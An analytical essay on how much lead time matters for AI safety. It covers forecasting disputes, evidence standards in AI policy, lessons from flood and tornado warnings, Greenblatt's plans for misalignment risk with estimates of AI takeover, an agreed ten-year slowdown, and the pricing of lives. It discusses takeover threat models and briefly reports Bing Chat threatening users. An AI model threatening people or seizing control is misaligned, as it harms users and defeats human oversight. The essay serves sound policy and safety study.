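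One person who replied to Elmore agreed about planning around a median but disagreed about forecasts. Many of the people who will make the most important decisions do not expect dramatic AI within a decade, and data-based forecasts have persuaded some of them, including some in governments, to pay attention. Better forecasts would also help people choose between projects. In the example, if the chance of arrival in 12 years fell to 10 percent and the other two dates shared the rest equally, the fast project would win by 24 to 18. Elmore answered that the public already has enough evidence, and that forecasts create panic and invite people to quibble over details.

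Both describe the rule that debate is worth its time only if it can change a decision. A campaign for an immediate pause passes Elmore's test because its demand is the same for almost any date. The date matters more to someone choosing between a three-month evaluation and a five-year doctorate. Neither side measured how many hours people spend on forecasting or what they would otherwise have done with that time.

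Forecasts can also directly reduce lead time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring the technology closer. One of the LessWrong commenters was harsher, writing that OpenAI was itself one of the field's plans for dealing with AI risk, and that it sped up AI development.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues for planning across the whole range of credible dates for transformative AI. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Even forecasters known for predicting early dates have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at almost everything, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80 percent interval ends after 2050. He gives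 a 28 percent chance that it arrives in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ord gives two reasons not to wait for a better estimate of when AI will arrive: experts will probably still disagree when it does, and by then only blunt responses will be possible. So waiting for agreement on a date has almost no option value, whatever the value of waiting to learn other things. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more in case AI comes early. He suspects that AI safety specialists make the opposite mistake by neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results.

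After *The Precipice* came out, Toby Ord decided there was no time to write another book. He now thinks that was a mistake, because he puts the chance of transformative AI within the next five years at only about one in five, which leaves a new book with 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. That figure is somewhat generous, since a book published shortly before transformative AI arrives would have little time to influence anyone. Still, his is a rare first-hand account of losing time by expecting the technology too soon.

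What counts as a short timeline has also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" expected human-level AI in about ten to twenty years, and argued for starting at once because preparation is slow. People with "long timelines" expected no sign of it within 30 years, if it came this century at all. Many who now count as sceptics expect it in ten or twenty years, so by the old standard they too have a reason to start preparing.

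That movement in the forecasts is well documented, but it does not show that they are accurate. Average predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an older review of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasts also depend on the definition used. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

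A climate campaigner describes a similar distraction in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026). Activists spent over a decade debating at what temperature warming became dangerous, and many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff. In 2024, the first full year above it, the movement had to explain that it had not lost. The campaigner recommends asking which preparations would be useful in any scenario. This is a personal recollection, and the temperature targets also gave advocates a standard to hold governments to.

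### Demanding evidence before acting

Governments face the same argument about evidence. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to explain why the evidence dilemma it describes is so hard. People already use AI for fraud and blackmail, but there is little systematic data on how often, and little evidence on how well existing safeguards work in practice. So officials are unsure how large the danger is and how much of it a given rule would prevent.

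Xavier proposes that governments act now on documented harms. For harms not yet documented, they would write down in advance which capabilities or incidents will trigger stricter controls, and review the list every three or six months. He presents this as a synthesis of other people's work and has not tested it.

The dilemma became a political fight in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, which covers AI policy, pointed out that many of the people demanding evidence-based policy already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

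In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to meet it. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise firms not to write dangers down, because opposing lawyers can use such records in court. Researchers tend to study what they can measure easily, so subtle or delayed harms get less attention.

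In their remedy, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which require developers to register it, assess its risks, or report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence and cost little. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

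The count measures laws rather than safety. The claim that demands for evidence cause delay rests on argument and on a selective set of historical examples. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess whether certain quotations come from opponents of AI regulation or from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations do resemble each other, but the warnings about tobacco and climate change proved right, and people also demand proof when a warning is wrong. The example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded, does not quite fit either, because by Casper and colleagues' own account the engineers had safety warnings and neglected them, so the problem was unused evidence rather than missing evidence.

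They also criticise the best-known academic call for evidence-based AI policy because it did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know this, but it does not refute the article, which asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), written a year later by most of the same researchers, warns that evidence does not automatically shape policy, because policymaking is inherently messy. The two camps disagree less about costly, binding restrictions than their slogans suggest. They could disagree about whether a given reporting rule is a heavy commitment, but someone could find out by measuring what it costs companies to comply.

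### Building the capacity to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate well later. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably finish too late. In the meantime, governments should gather information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, evaluate models, and help companies guard their systems against theft.

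Several of these measures also appear on Casper and colleagues' list. Casper and colleagues fear that calls for caution will delay regulation, while Winter and Bullock fear that governments will regulate too soon. Their agreement on reporting, testing and whistleblower protection is some evidence that these steps are worth taking under either view.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They would commit almost unlimited money and political effort, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify this "a thousand times over". They don't estimate how much the risk would fall, so the multiple has no basis. Money may not be the main limit either. They report that private employers can pay AI experts many times a government salary, and an expert hired for one task is unavailable for another.

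Critics might reply that a government with more power to act will act too often, or will use its power against opponents. Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposal because of the second danger. Their proposal is weaker on timing. They want regulation when and if the need for it becomes clear, and Bullock (2026) repeated in July that capacity should be ready "when and if" transformative systems exist. People who disagree about the risk today will probably also disagree about when the need has become clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers more definite triggers for revising assumptions, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

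### Early rules that are hard to undo

The opposing argument is that early rules lock in mistakes. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They want policymakers to avoid commitments based on speculative estimates.

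The poor record of AI predictions supports them on the first point. But doing nothing also assumes a probability. An official who rejects every estimate can still work out the probability at which a measure would break even, and ask whether anyone could be confident that the true probability is lower. Hardly anyone could be for an incident-reporting rule that costs very little, but the objection is much stronger against a ban on large models.

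Winter and Bullock give the example of a rule that came too early, Congress's 1992 law on home audio recording. Personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. American laws are also hard to replace, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development, and discourage research, a loss nobody can count because the research never happens. These are serious reasons to hesitate over a proposal as large as the ten-year postponement in *AI 2040*. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty that would ban frontier AI development outright, and think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

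However, a decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium, as they did premature regulation, because it would have closed off options before anyone knew which the country would need.

Two examples, a home-recording law and a failed moratorium, are too few to show how often early rules go wrong. Nobody in this debate has counted how many early technology laws governments later repealed, amended or ignored.

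### The European postponement of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is a test of how hard early rules are to change. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for one group, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, and a year later for another, which includes AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. An amendment postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to The National Law Review.

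The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for complying with the law were not ready and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Companies forced to comply without standards might have spent money on the wrong measures. Digital-rights groups replied that the delay would leave people without protection from systems already in use, and that the Union was weakening the law under industry pressure before trying the rules.

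Both sides have a point, but they are describing different parts of the loss formula. The Commission is describing W, the wasted compliance work that waiting avoids, and its critics are describing the harm done during another 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. Most of this harm is probably steady rather than compounding, as when a biased hiring system rejects similar numbers of people each month. But W is large only if good standards arrive in time, and if they are late again, the Union will have allowed the extra harm for little gain.

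The Commission asked European standards bodies to start work on the standards in 2023, before the Act was final, but three years was still not enough time to finish them. An earlier start could have avoided having to choose between unclear rules and delayed ones.

The episode also weakens the claim that early rules are almost impossible to change, at least in Europe, where legislators amended this one within two years. But deadlines are easier to change than principles, and rules may be easier to loosen than to tighten.

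Liu suggests measuring such delays from when somebody verifies a change in how people use a technology until an institution does something substantive, such as changing an enforceable obligation, opening a formal review, or delivering material help. Statements and preliminary consultations don't count. Liu designed the measure for robots, but it would also suit hiring software. For that software, measuring to the date the AI Act came into force gives a delay about three years and four months shorter than measuring to the date employers' high-risk systems have to comply.

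## How AI risk is thought to fall with added lead time

To value lost lead time, an analyst needs to know how expected harm changes with the amount of lead time, a relation called the lead-time curve. Researchers can estimate such curves for floods and tornadoes from records and simulations because these disasters happen often. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so its curve has to come from judgment. Analysts can use the weather curves to see which assumptions to question, but not to get numbers for AI.

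### Flood damage and hours of warning

Day (1970), in *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation*, simulated how much damage flood warnings could prevent in homes along the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States. Army engineers had already estimated the damage to each type of house at each depth of water without a warning. Day removed from their estimates the belongings that residents could carry to safety. He assumed that residents could save everything movable with more than 24 hours' warning, but only part of it with 12 to 24 hours.

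Without warnings, simulated floods did about $3 million of damage to these homes in an average year. Warnings of 12 to 24 hours reduced the damage by 22 percent, and longer ones by 30 percent. Evacuation could not reduce it much further, however early the warning came, because most of the damage was to things people could not carry. In one of the more expensive houses, water three feet above the first floor did $14,655 of damage, including $6,750 to the building's shell.

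The US Geological Survey takes two earlier points from a graph that Day proposed. Four hours of warning cut the damage by about 10 percent, and another eight hours cut it by a further 12.

| Warning | Damage avoided | Gain per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| From none to 4 hours | Rises from 0 to 10% | 2.5 points |
| From 4 to 12 hours | Rises from 10% to 22% | 1.5 points |
| From 12 to just over 24 hours | Rises from 22% to 30% | About 0.7 points |

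Someone who measured only the first four hours and assumed the same gain per hour for a whole day would predict a saving of 60 percent, twice Day's figure.

Day's main results assume that everyone responds to the warning. When he instead assumed that between a quarter and three-quarters of homeowners respond, depending on how high their houses stand, the yearly saving in one part of Harrisburg fell from $37,000 to $26,000. In the town of Carbondale, even a full evacuation with everyone taking part saved nothing, because water seeped into basements so often that residents had already moved many of their belongings out permanently. Because places differ so much, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1996) uses Day's curve as a generic check on whether a claimed benefit is too large, and prefers a separate curve for each site.

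Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021), in *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning*, used data on actual losses to test how much people's response to warnings matters. From telephone interviews about 4,468 cases of flood damage in Germany between 2002 and 2013, they compared households that were alike in water depth, flood experience and other respects. Warnings reduced losses only when people knew what to do. In those cases, warnings saved an average of about 10,000 euros in damage to buildings, compared with an average loss of 48,000 euros, according to the same team's *Flood early warning can significantly mitigate monetary damage* (2022). People who had prepared long before the flood were more likely to know what to do.

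The interviews took place months after the floods, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. People who lost little may wrongly remember that they knew what to do, just as Fischhoff's students remembered their predictions as more accurate than they were. But the result makes sense, because an hour of warning is much more useful to someone who already knows which valve to close than to someone who has to find out.

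More warning can also make the outcome worse, because longer-range forecasts are less reliable. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, found that there is a best lead time, which depends on the uncertainty of the forecast and the cost of responding. A hypothetical river floods ten times. Warnings six hours ahead catch nine of the floods and include three false alarms. Each response costs 4 and each flood caught saves 20, so the net saving is 9 × 20 − 12 × 4 = 132. Warnings a day ahead save 25 per flood caught, but they catch only seven floods and include ten false alarms, so the net saving falls to 7 × 25 − 17 × 4 = 107.

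### Tornado deaths and minutes of warning

Simmons and Sutter's *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008) covers tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times. The results for deaths were mixed, and extra lead time saved lives only up to about 15 minutes. In a later student paper, Chatwin writes that tornadoes with more than 30 minutes of warning were as deadly in their model as tornadoes with none.

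An extra quarter of an hour may stop helping because people use it badly. After tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri killed 23 people, eight of them in cars, Simmons told Live Science that longer warnings might encourage dangerous behavior such as trying to escape by car, since a car is far more dangerous than a house. He did not know whether the eight had been trying to outrun the storm, and the study's data could not show how people died.

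Another explanation is that the most violent tornadoes may be the easiest to predict. They would then get the longest warnings and also kill the most people, so longer warnings would be associated with more deaths even if every extra minute helped. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for the features of each tornado, but such adjustments are never perfect.

Tornado forecasters could give people more time by issuing warnings on weaker evidence, but this would raise more false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that expected deaths rise by 12 to 29 percent when an area's share of false alarms is one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between areas. That effect is about as large as the effect of lead time, so accepting more false alarms to gain lead time would probably not save lives.

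### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the two ends of a possible curve relating AI risk to lead time. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five responses to misalignment, each needing less political will than the one before.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
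| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures time for a focused effort | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its competitive lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | Almost none |

Under Plan A, people have time for extensive safety research while AI improves slowly and under control. Under Plan C, the company has only months, so it aims to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky". Under Plan D, the team tries to get useful safety research from the AI systems and to prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, the best use of effort is to build political will for one of the other plans.

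Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems take control from humans at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. Going from Plan E to Plan A therefore adds about ten years of lead time and removes 68 percentage points of risk, an average of 6.8 points a year.

That average is a poor guide to what a company would gain from a few months, because different curves can pass through the same two points. The next table compares three invented curves, assuming a lead time of 5.5 months for Plan C and two years for Plan B. On the first curve, risk falls in a straight line. On the second, each year removes 21 percent of the remaining risk. On the third, most of the gain comes early, following r = 75 − 18.3 × ln(1 + 4t), where r is the risk in percent and t is the lead time in years.

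| Step | Straight line | Same share each year | Early gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no lead time to 5.5 months | 6.8 | 17 | 42 |
| From 5.5 months to 2 years | 6.8 | 13 | 14 |
| From 2 to 10 years | 6.8 | 5 | 3.5 |

*Fall in risk per added year, in percentage points.*

A competitive lead of 5.5 months lowers risk by about 3, 8 or 19 percentage points, depending on the curve. If the third curve is right, a company that wastes this lead does far more harm than a government that shortens a ten-year agreement by a year. If the straight line is right, the government does about twice as much harm as the company.

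The flood data make it more plausible that risk falls quickly with the first months of lead time and more slowly after that, because people do the easiest and most useful things first. Research that must be done in sequence is a reason to doubt this. If making AI safe takes five successive years of research and the early results protect nobody, the first months of lead time reduce the risk very little, and most of the reduction comes later.

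Both end points are Greenblatt's personal judgment. He came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, which is a good reason to take him seriously. But a contest can score only forecasts of events that happen within its time limit, and nobody has been able to test whether he is good at estimating the risk of a takeover.

### Time and political will

A more basic problem with reading the five plans as a lead-time curve is that other things change between them besides time. Plan A has ten years because several governments are worried enough to cooperate. Governments that worried would probably also fund safety research, inspect AI companies and stop projects that looked dangerous, which would reduce the risk even without extra time. This is clearest in Plans D and E. Neither has much lead time, so the difference in risk between them must come almost entirely from the team's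 effort.

Separating the two effects would require estimates for scenarios that Greenblatt's scheme leaves out, such as one with ten extra years in which hardly anyone does anything. The following table combines his two figures with two invented ones.

| | Almost no lead time | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any effort | 75% | 65% (invented) |
| Strong effort by governments and companies | 40% (invented) | 7% |

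Ten more years reduce the risk by 10 points (1 point a year) with hardly any effort, and by 33 points (3.3 a year) with strong effort. Both rates are well below the 6.8 points a year obtained by dividing the full 68-point reduction by ten years. Averaging over the two orders in which time and effort could be added, as for asbestos and smoking, attributes 21.5 of the 68 points to time and 46.5 to effort.

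The right figure for the loss formula depends on the counterfactual. If a country signed an agreement three years late, and the agreement would have brought inspections and research money, the estimate of what it lost should include the effort as well as the time. A company estimating what it lost by releasing a model three months early, with the same staff and rules, needs the effect of time alone. Multiplying three lost years by 6.8 means assuming that each year would also have brought a tenth of Plan A's political will.

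The invented figures follow the pattern Kreibich and colleagues found in Germany, where flood warnings reduced losses only if people knew how to respond. A decade in Plan E would be like a long flood warning to a household that does not know how to respond. However, people might not stay idle for ten years. Longer experience with AI could lead to accidents, which could create political will. Some of the effort would then result from the added time and should count toward its value.

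Political will can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Governments might agree to Plan A only after AI systems had done something frightening, which would happen more often in worlds where misalignment is hard to prevent. Plan A would then be tried on a harder problem than the other plans, so a simple comparison would understate how much time and effort help. Tornado warnings issued long in advance may look useless for the same reason, if they tend to come before the worst storms.

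A better way to estimate the curve is to ask forecasters how much the risk would fall if a company had six more months before it built a dangerous system, with everything else, including the rules, unchanged. Supporters of a slowdown like Plan A have said they were trying to survey the thinkers they most respect on how the chance of alignment success changes with years of lead time, but they do not appear to have published any results. Even a good survey would measure opinion, and a group chosen because the organisers respect its members may agree more than experts in general do.

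### A ten-year delay by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) gives the fullest description of how the world might gain ten years. Under its proposed deal to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips, track where they are, and audit each other's data centres. AI research becomes public, so outsiders can see how close anyone is to a dangerous system and criticise the arguments that it is safe. Ordinary use of AI continues, and the economy grows very fast.

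The scenario follows a single path on which the deal survives, but its creators see about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or weakens significantly before 2040. They see about a 10 percent chance that a secret project builds AI better than top human experts by then without being caught. Such a project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and it would have to evade both the audits and the monitoring of legal AI systems.

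If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. They are probably not independent, since the discovery of a secret project could end the agreement, and the end of the agreement would remove the need for secrecy. An estimate of the agreement's value has to include the cases in which it fails. If the risk is 7 percent when the agreement holds and 40 percent when it breaks down, and the two outcomes are equally likely, the overall risk is 23.5 percent. Greenblatt's 7 percent may already allow for some breakdowns, in which case this calculation would count them twice.

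A deal that breaks down may still have been worth making. If it lasts until 2036, researchers will have gained six years, and whatever they learned will still be available. In a scenario built on public research, though, the leading company would no longer be far ahead of its rivals. When the race resumed, it might have no lead left to use, making Plan C impossible.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think no agreement could provide ten years of lead time. One argues that once millions of AI systems are working at the level of top human experts, superintelligence will follow within a few years regardless of regulation. A member of the team behind the scenario replied by asking who would build it, since legal AI research would be closely supervised and illegal research would lack chips. The critic also believes that people would lose control of so many capable systems even before anyone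 built a superintelligent one, in which case the years up to 2040 would not be safe years of preparation.

*Rivals who need fewer chips.* Controlling chips is a good way to stop rivals from catching up only if dangerous AI requires a great many chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that if researchers keep sharing ideas freely, someone will find a way to build it on modest hardware. The reader proposes restricting AI research to people with a security clearance, making it a serious crime to pass on advances, and keeping Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones at all times.

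Another commenter objected that if someone discovered such a method, both governments would know it, and each could run it without the other finding out. The reader conceded that this would be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only the two governments had the method. The restrictions are meant only to postpone the discovery. Daniel Kokotajlo's team is open to stricter limits if the political will appears, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Both sides are therefore weighing a longer delay, which secrecy may bring, against better use of the delay, which openness may allow.

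How soon a small project could find such a method depends partly on how much the research itself relies on large computers. One commenter who thinks the danger is limited estimates that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on computing power. If so, a project with few chips would also be slow to find a method that needs only a few.

The scenario holds back improvements in algorithms but allows companies to keep building data centres. If the deal then ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips at once. If the world's stock of AI chips had doubled every year for eight years, it would be 256 times as large as at the start, and the final stretch to superintelligence could take far less time than it would have taken in 2030. *How to think about slowing AI* gives a similar warning about temporary pauses, but the loss could be larger here, because the safety work that is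 only possible on the newest systems would have to fit into that final stretch.

The scenario's answer is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's chips if the other breaks the agreement. A contributor from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, would prefer to avoid the build-up. He would restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, which he expects to be much slower without the chips. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less computing power for curing diseases and for safety research, which would limit what people could do with the added time.

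*Agreements that decay.* People who support a controlled slowdown have run war games of such agreements, and report that they often broke down. This limits what anyone can gain by planning a longer delay. Suppose a deal has the same chance of collapsing every year, and an even chance of lasting ten years. The delay it produces, on average, is

(1 − 2^(−n/10)) × 10 / ln 2

where n is the number of years it is supposed to last.

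| Planned length | Chance of lasting that long | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 7.2 years |
| 20 years | 25% | 10.8 years |
| 30 years | 12.5% | 12.6 years |

If the yearly chance of collapse stays constant, extending the agreement's planned length from 10 to 30 years adds only 5.4 years to how long it lasts on average. But that chance might fall as inspectors gain experience and the two countries come to trust each other, or rise as new leaders take office and more countries become able to build advanced AI. War games played over a few hours are weak evidence of whether it would fall or rise.

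Some people think ten years of added lead time is far too little. *AI 2040* includes an alternative, Plan S, under which governments shut down advanced AI development altogether, and its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years. One supporter suggests that humanity may be further from understanding how to align a superintelligence than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, ten years of research on present methods would achieve very little, so the first decade of added lead time would barely reduce risk.

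One supporter of Plan S would use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation can decide whether and how to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo replied that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. He added that more intelligent people might build superintelligence sooner. He still considers Plan S a serious proposal, and his team thinks it might be better than Plan A.

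The two camps also disagree about how much safety research can be done in a year. Under Plan A, researchers could use AI systems that are very capable but still controllable, so they might do several years' worth of safety research each year. Under a shutdown, people would have to do most of the work themselves. Supporters of a shutdown think that an AI capable of doing the hardest parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust. If so, Plan A would not deliver the extra productivity. But if they are wrong, a 25-year shutdown could achieve less than ten years of supervised progress, and the agreement would be much less likely to last 25 years than ten.

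The plans may differ less in practice. Both begin by bringing the race under control, and an international body that had ordered a shutdown could later allow development to resume slowly. A government that wanted ten years of lead time and one that wanted thirty could therefore begin with the same inspections and register of chips, and decide later when to stop.

### Whether effort does more good before an early or a late arrival

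People who can't choose how much lead time the world gets still have to decide which future to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt's estimates favored preparing for an early arrival, mainly because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. The lead-time curve adds another consideration: how much the risk can still be changed.

Suppose one research project raises the odds of avoiding an AI takeover by a tenth, no matter when AI arrives. If the risk of takeover without the project is 75 percent, the odds of success are 25 to 75. The project raises them to 27.5 to 75, which lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points. The same project lowers a 7 percent risk by 0.6 points, because there is little risk left to remove. It lowers a 99 percent risk by only 0.1 points, because success is still very unlikely.

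| Risk without the project | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 7% | 0.6 |

Effort does the most good where the outcome is most uncertain. If the risk of disaster is 75 percent when AI arrives early and 7 percent when it arrives late, a given project does about three times as much good in the early case. But someone who thinks an early arrival is almost certain to end in disaster should focus more on the late case, where effort is more likely to change the outcome.

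A late arrival also gives slow work more time to pay off, as Ord argued. Preventing a takeover may be worth more after a long preparation, if people have used the time to agree on how to share the benefits and prevent a small group from seizing power. If that made success three times as valuable, it would cancel the project's advantage under an early arrival.

Similar reasoning applies to the choice between Greenblatt's plans. On Greenblatt's figures, making Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plans C and D together had a 60 percent chance, research that lowered the risk under both by 2 points would lower the overall risk by 1.2 points. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and stresses the importance of the staff and leaders of AI companies. A diplomat who could make an international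 agreement 3 percentage points more likely would choose differently, since this would lower the overall risk by about 2 points if the alternative was Plan E.

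## Putting a price on a lost year

If a late start adds half a percentage point to each American's risk of death, the expected toll in a population of 340 million is 1.7 million deaths, though the actual number could be zero or far higher. The gain from waiting is mostly money, so an analyst has to put a dollar value on the deaths before subtracting that gain from the loss.

### The value of a statistical life

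American agencies convert lives into money with the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it as the total that a large group would pay for a small cut in each member's risk of dying, when the cuts add up to one fewer expected death a year. It is therefore not the price of saving a particular person. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is the $5 million they would together pay to prevent one expected death.

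Many economists value a statistical life at a round $10 million, but agencies use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* reports an EPA figure of about $11.7 million. Using the transport figure instead of $10 million raises any estimate of the value of lives lost by 42 percent.

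According to the EPA (2024), the value should ideally reflect the preferences of the people at risk and the kind of risk they face, but analysts rarely have the time or money to measure this, so they borrow estimates from existing studies. Age is one point of dispute. America's consumer-safety regulator proposed counting children at twice the adult value, and a Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's comment that there was "no sound rationale" for the regulator's approach. About a fifth of Americans are children, so the doubling would raise the total by about a fifth for a danger to everyone.

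A bigger problem is that $10 million a life is a convention rather than a measured value for risks this large. The EPA (2021) notes that its policies generally make marginal changes in relatively small risks. A half-point risk is 500 times as large as the one in the $50 example. At $10 million a life, removing it would be worth $50,000 a person, or $200,000 for a family of four, which many families do not have. The usual value therefore probably overstates what people could pay to remove a large risk. It may understate what they would demand to accept one, since most people would not accept any sum for near-certain death.

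### Jones's model of spending against AI risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this convention to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. Stanford GSB (2026) compares this with American output of about $86,000 a person per year. The payment protects all the years a person has left, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person.

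Jones also compares AI with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole 1 percent, but real spending removes only part of a risk. Jones's model accounts for this with a few assumptions:

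- Developers will build advanced AI in any case, and people can only choose how much to spend on making it safer.
- If nobody spends anything, there is a 1 percent chance of human extinction, which comes as a single event after ten years.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own remaining lives.

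If X is total spending, measured in years of national output, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

With these inputs, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best level is 8.3 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, and the best level averaged 8.1 percent. In 65 percent of the runs, it was best to spend at least 1 percent, and in a third it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

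These results look too high for the inputs. In the model, a person's remaining life after the ten years is worth about 120 years of income today, so eliminating the half percentage point of risk that spending can remove is worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 0.6 years of income. Spending a full year's output removes half of that risk, so it costs one year of income and returns 0.3. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 42 cents each. The working paper's equations appear to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is included, the best level of spending under the baseline inputs is zero.

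This does not affect the $100,000 step, and it does not show that spending on AI safety is wasteful. Jones chose a cautious figure for the risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the full cost included, the best level of spending is about 8 percent of output a year. The conclusion therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove, and neither is known.

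The model also assumes that only total spending affects the risk, so people who start late can catch up by spending more each year. Jones's results reflect this, as the best share to spend each year rises from 10.2 percent with 20 years left to 16.9 percent with five. The model would understate the cost of a lost year for serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before it.

### Deaths while the technology is held back

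Jones takes the arrival of AI as given. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch superintelligence and counts the people who die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where the patient could die on the operating table or while waiting for a better surgeon.

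His simplest case compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

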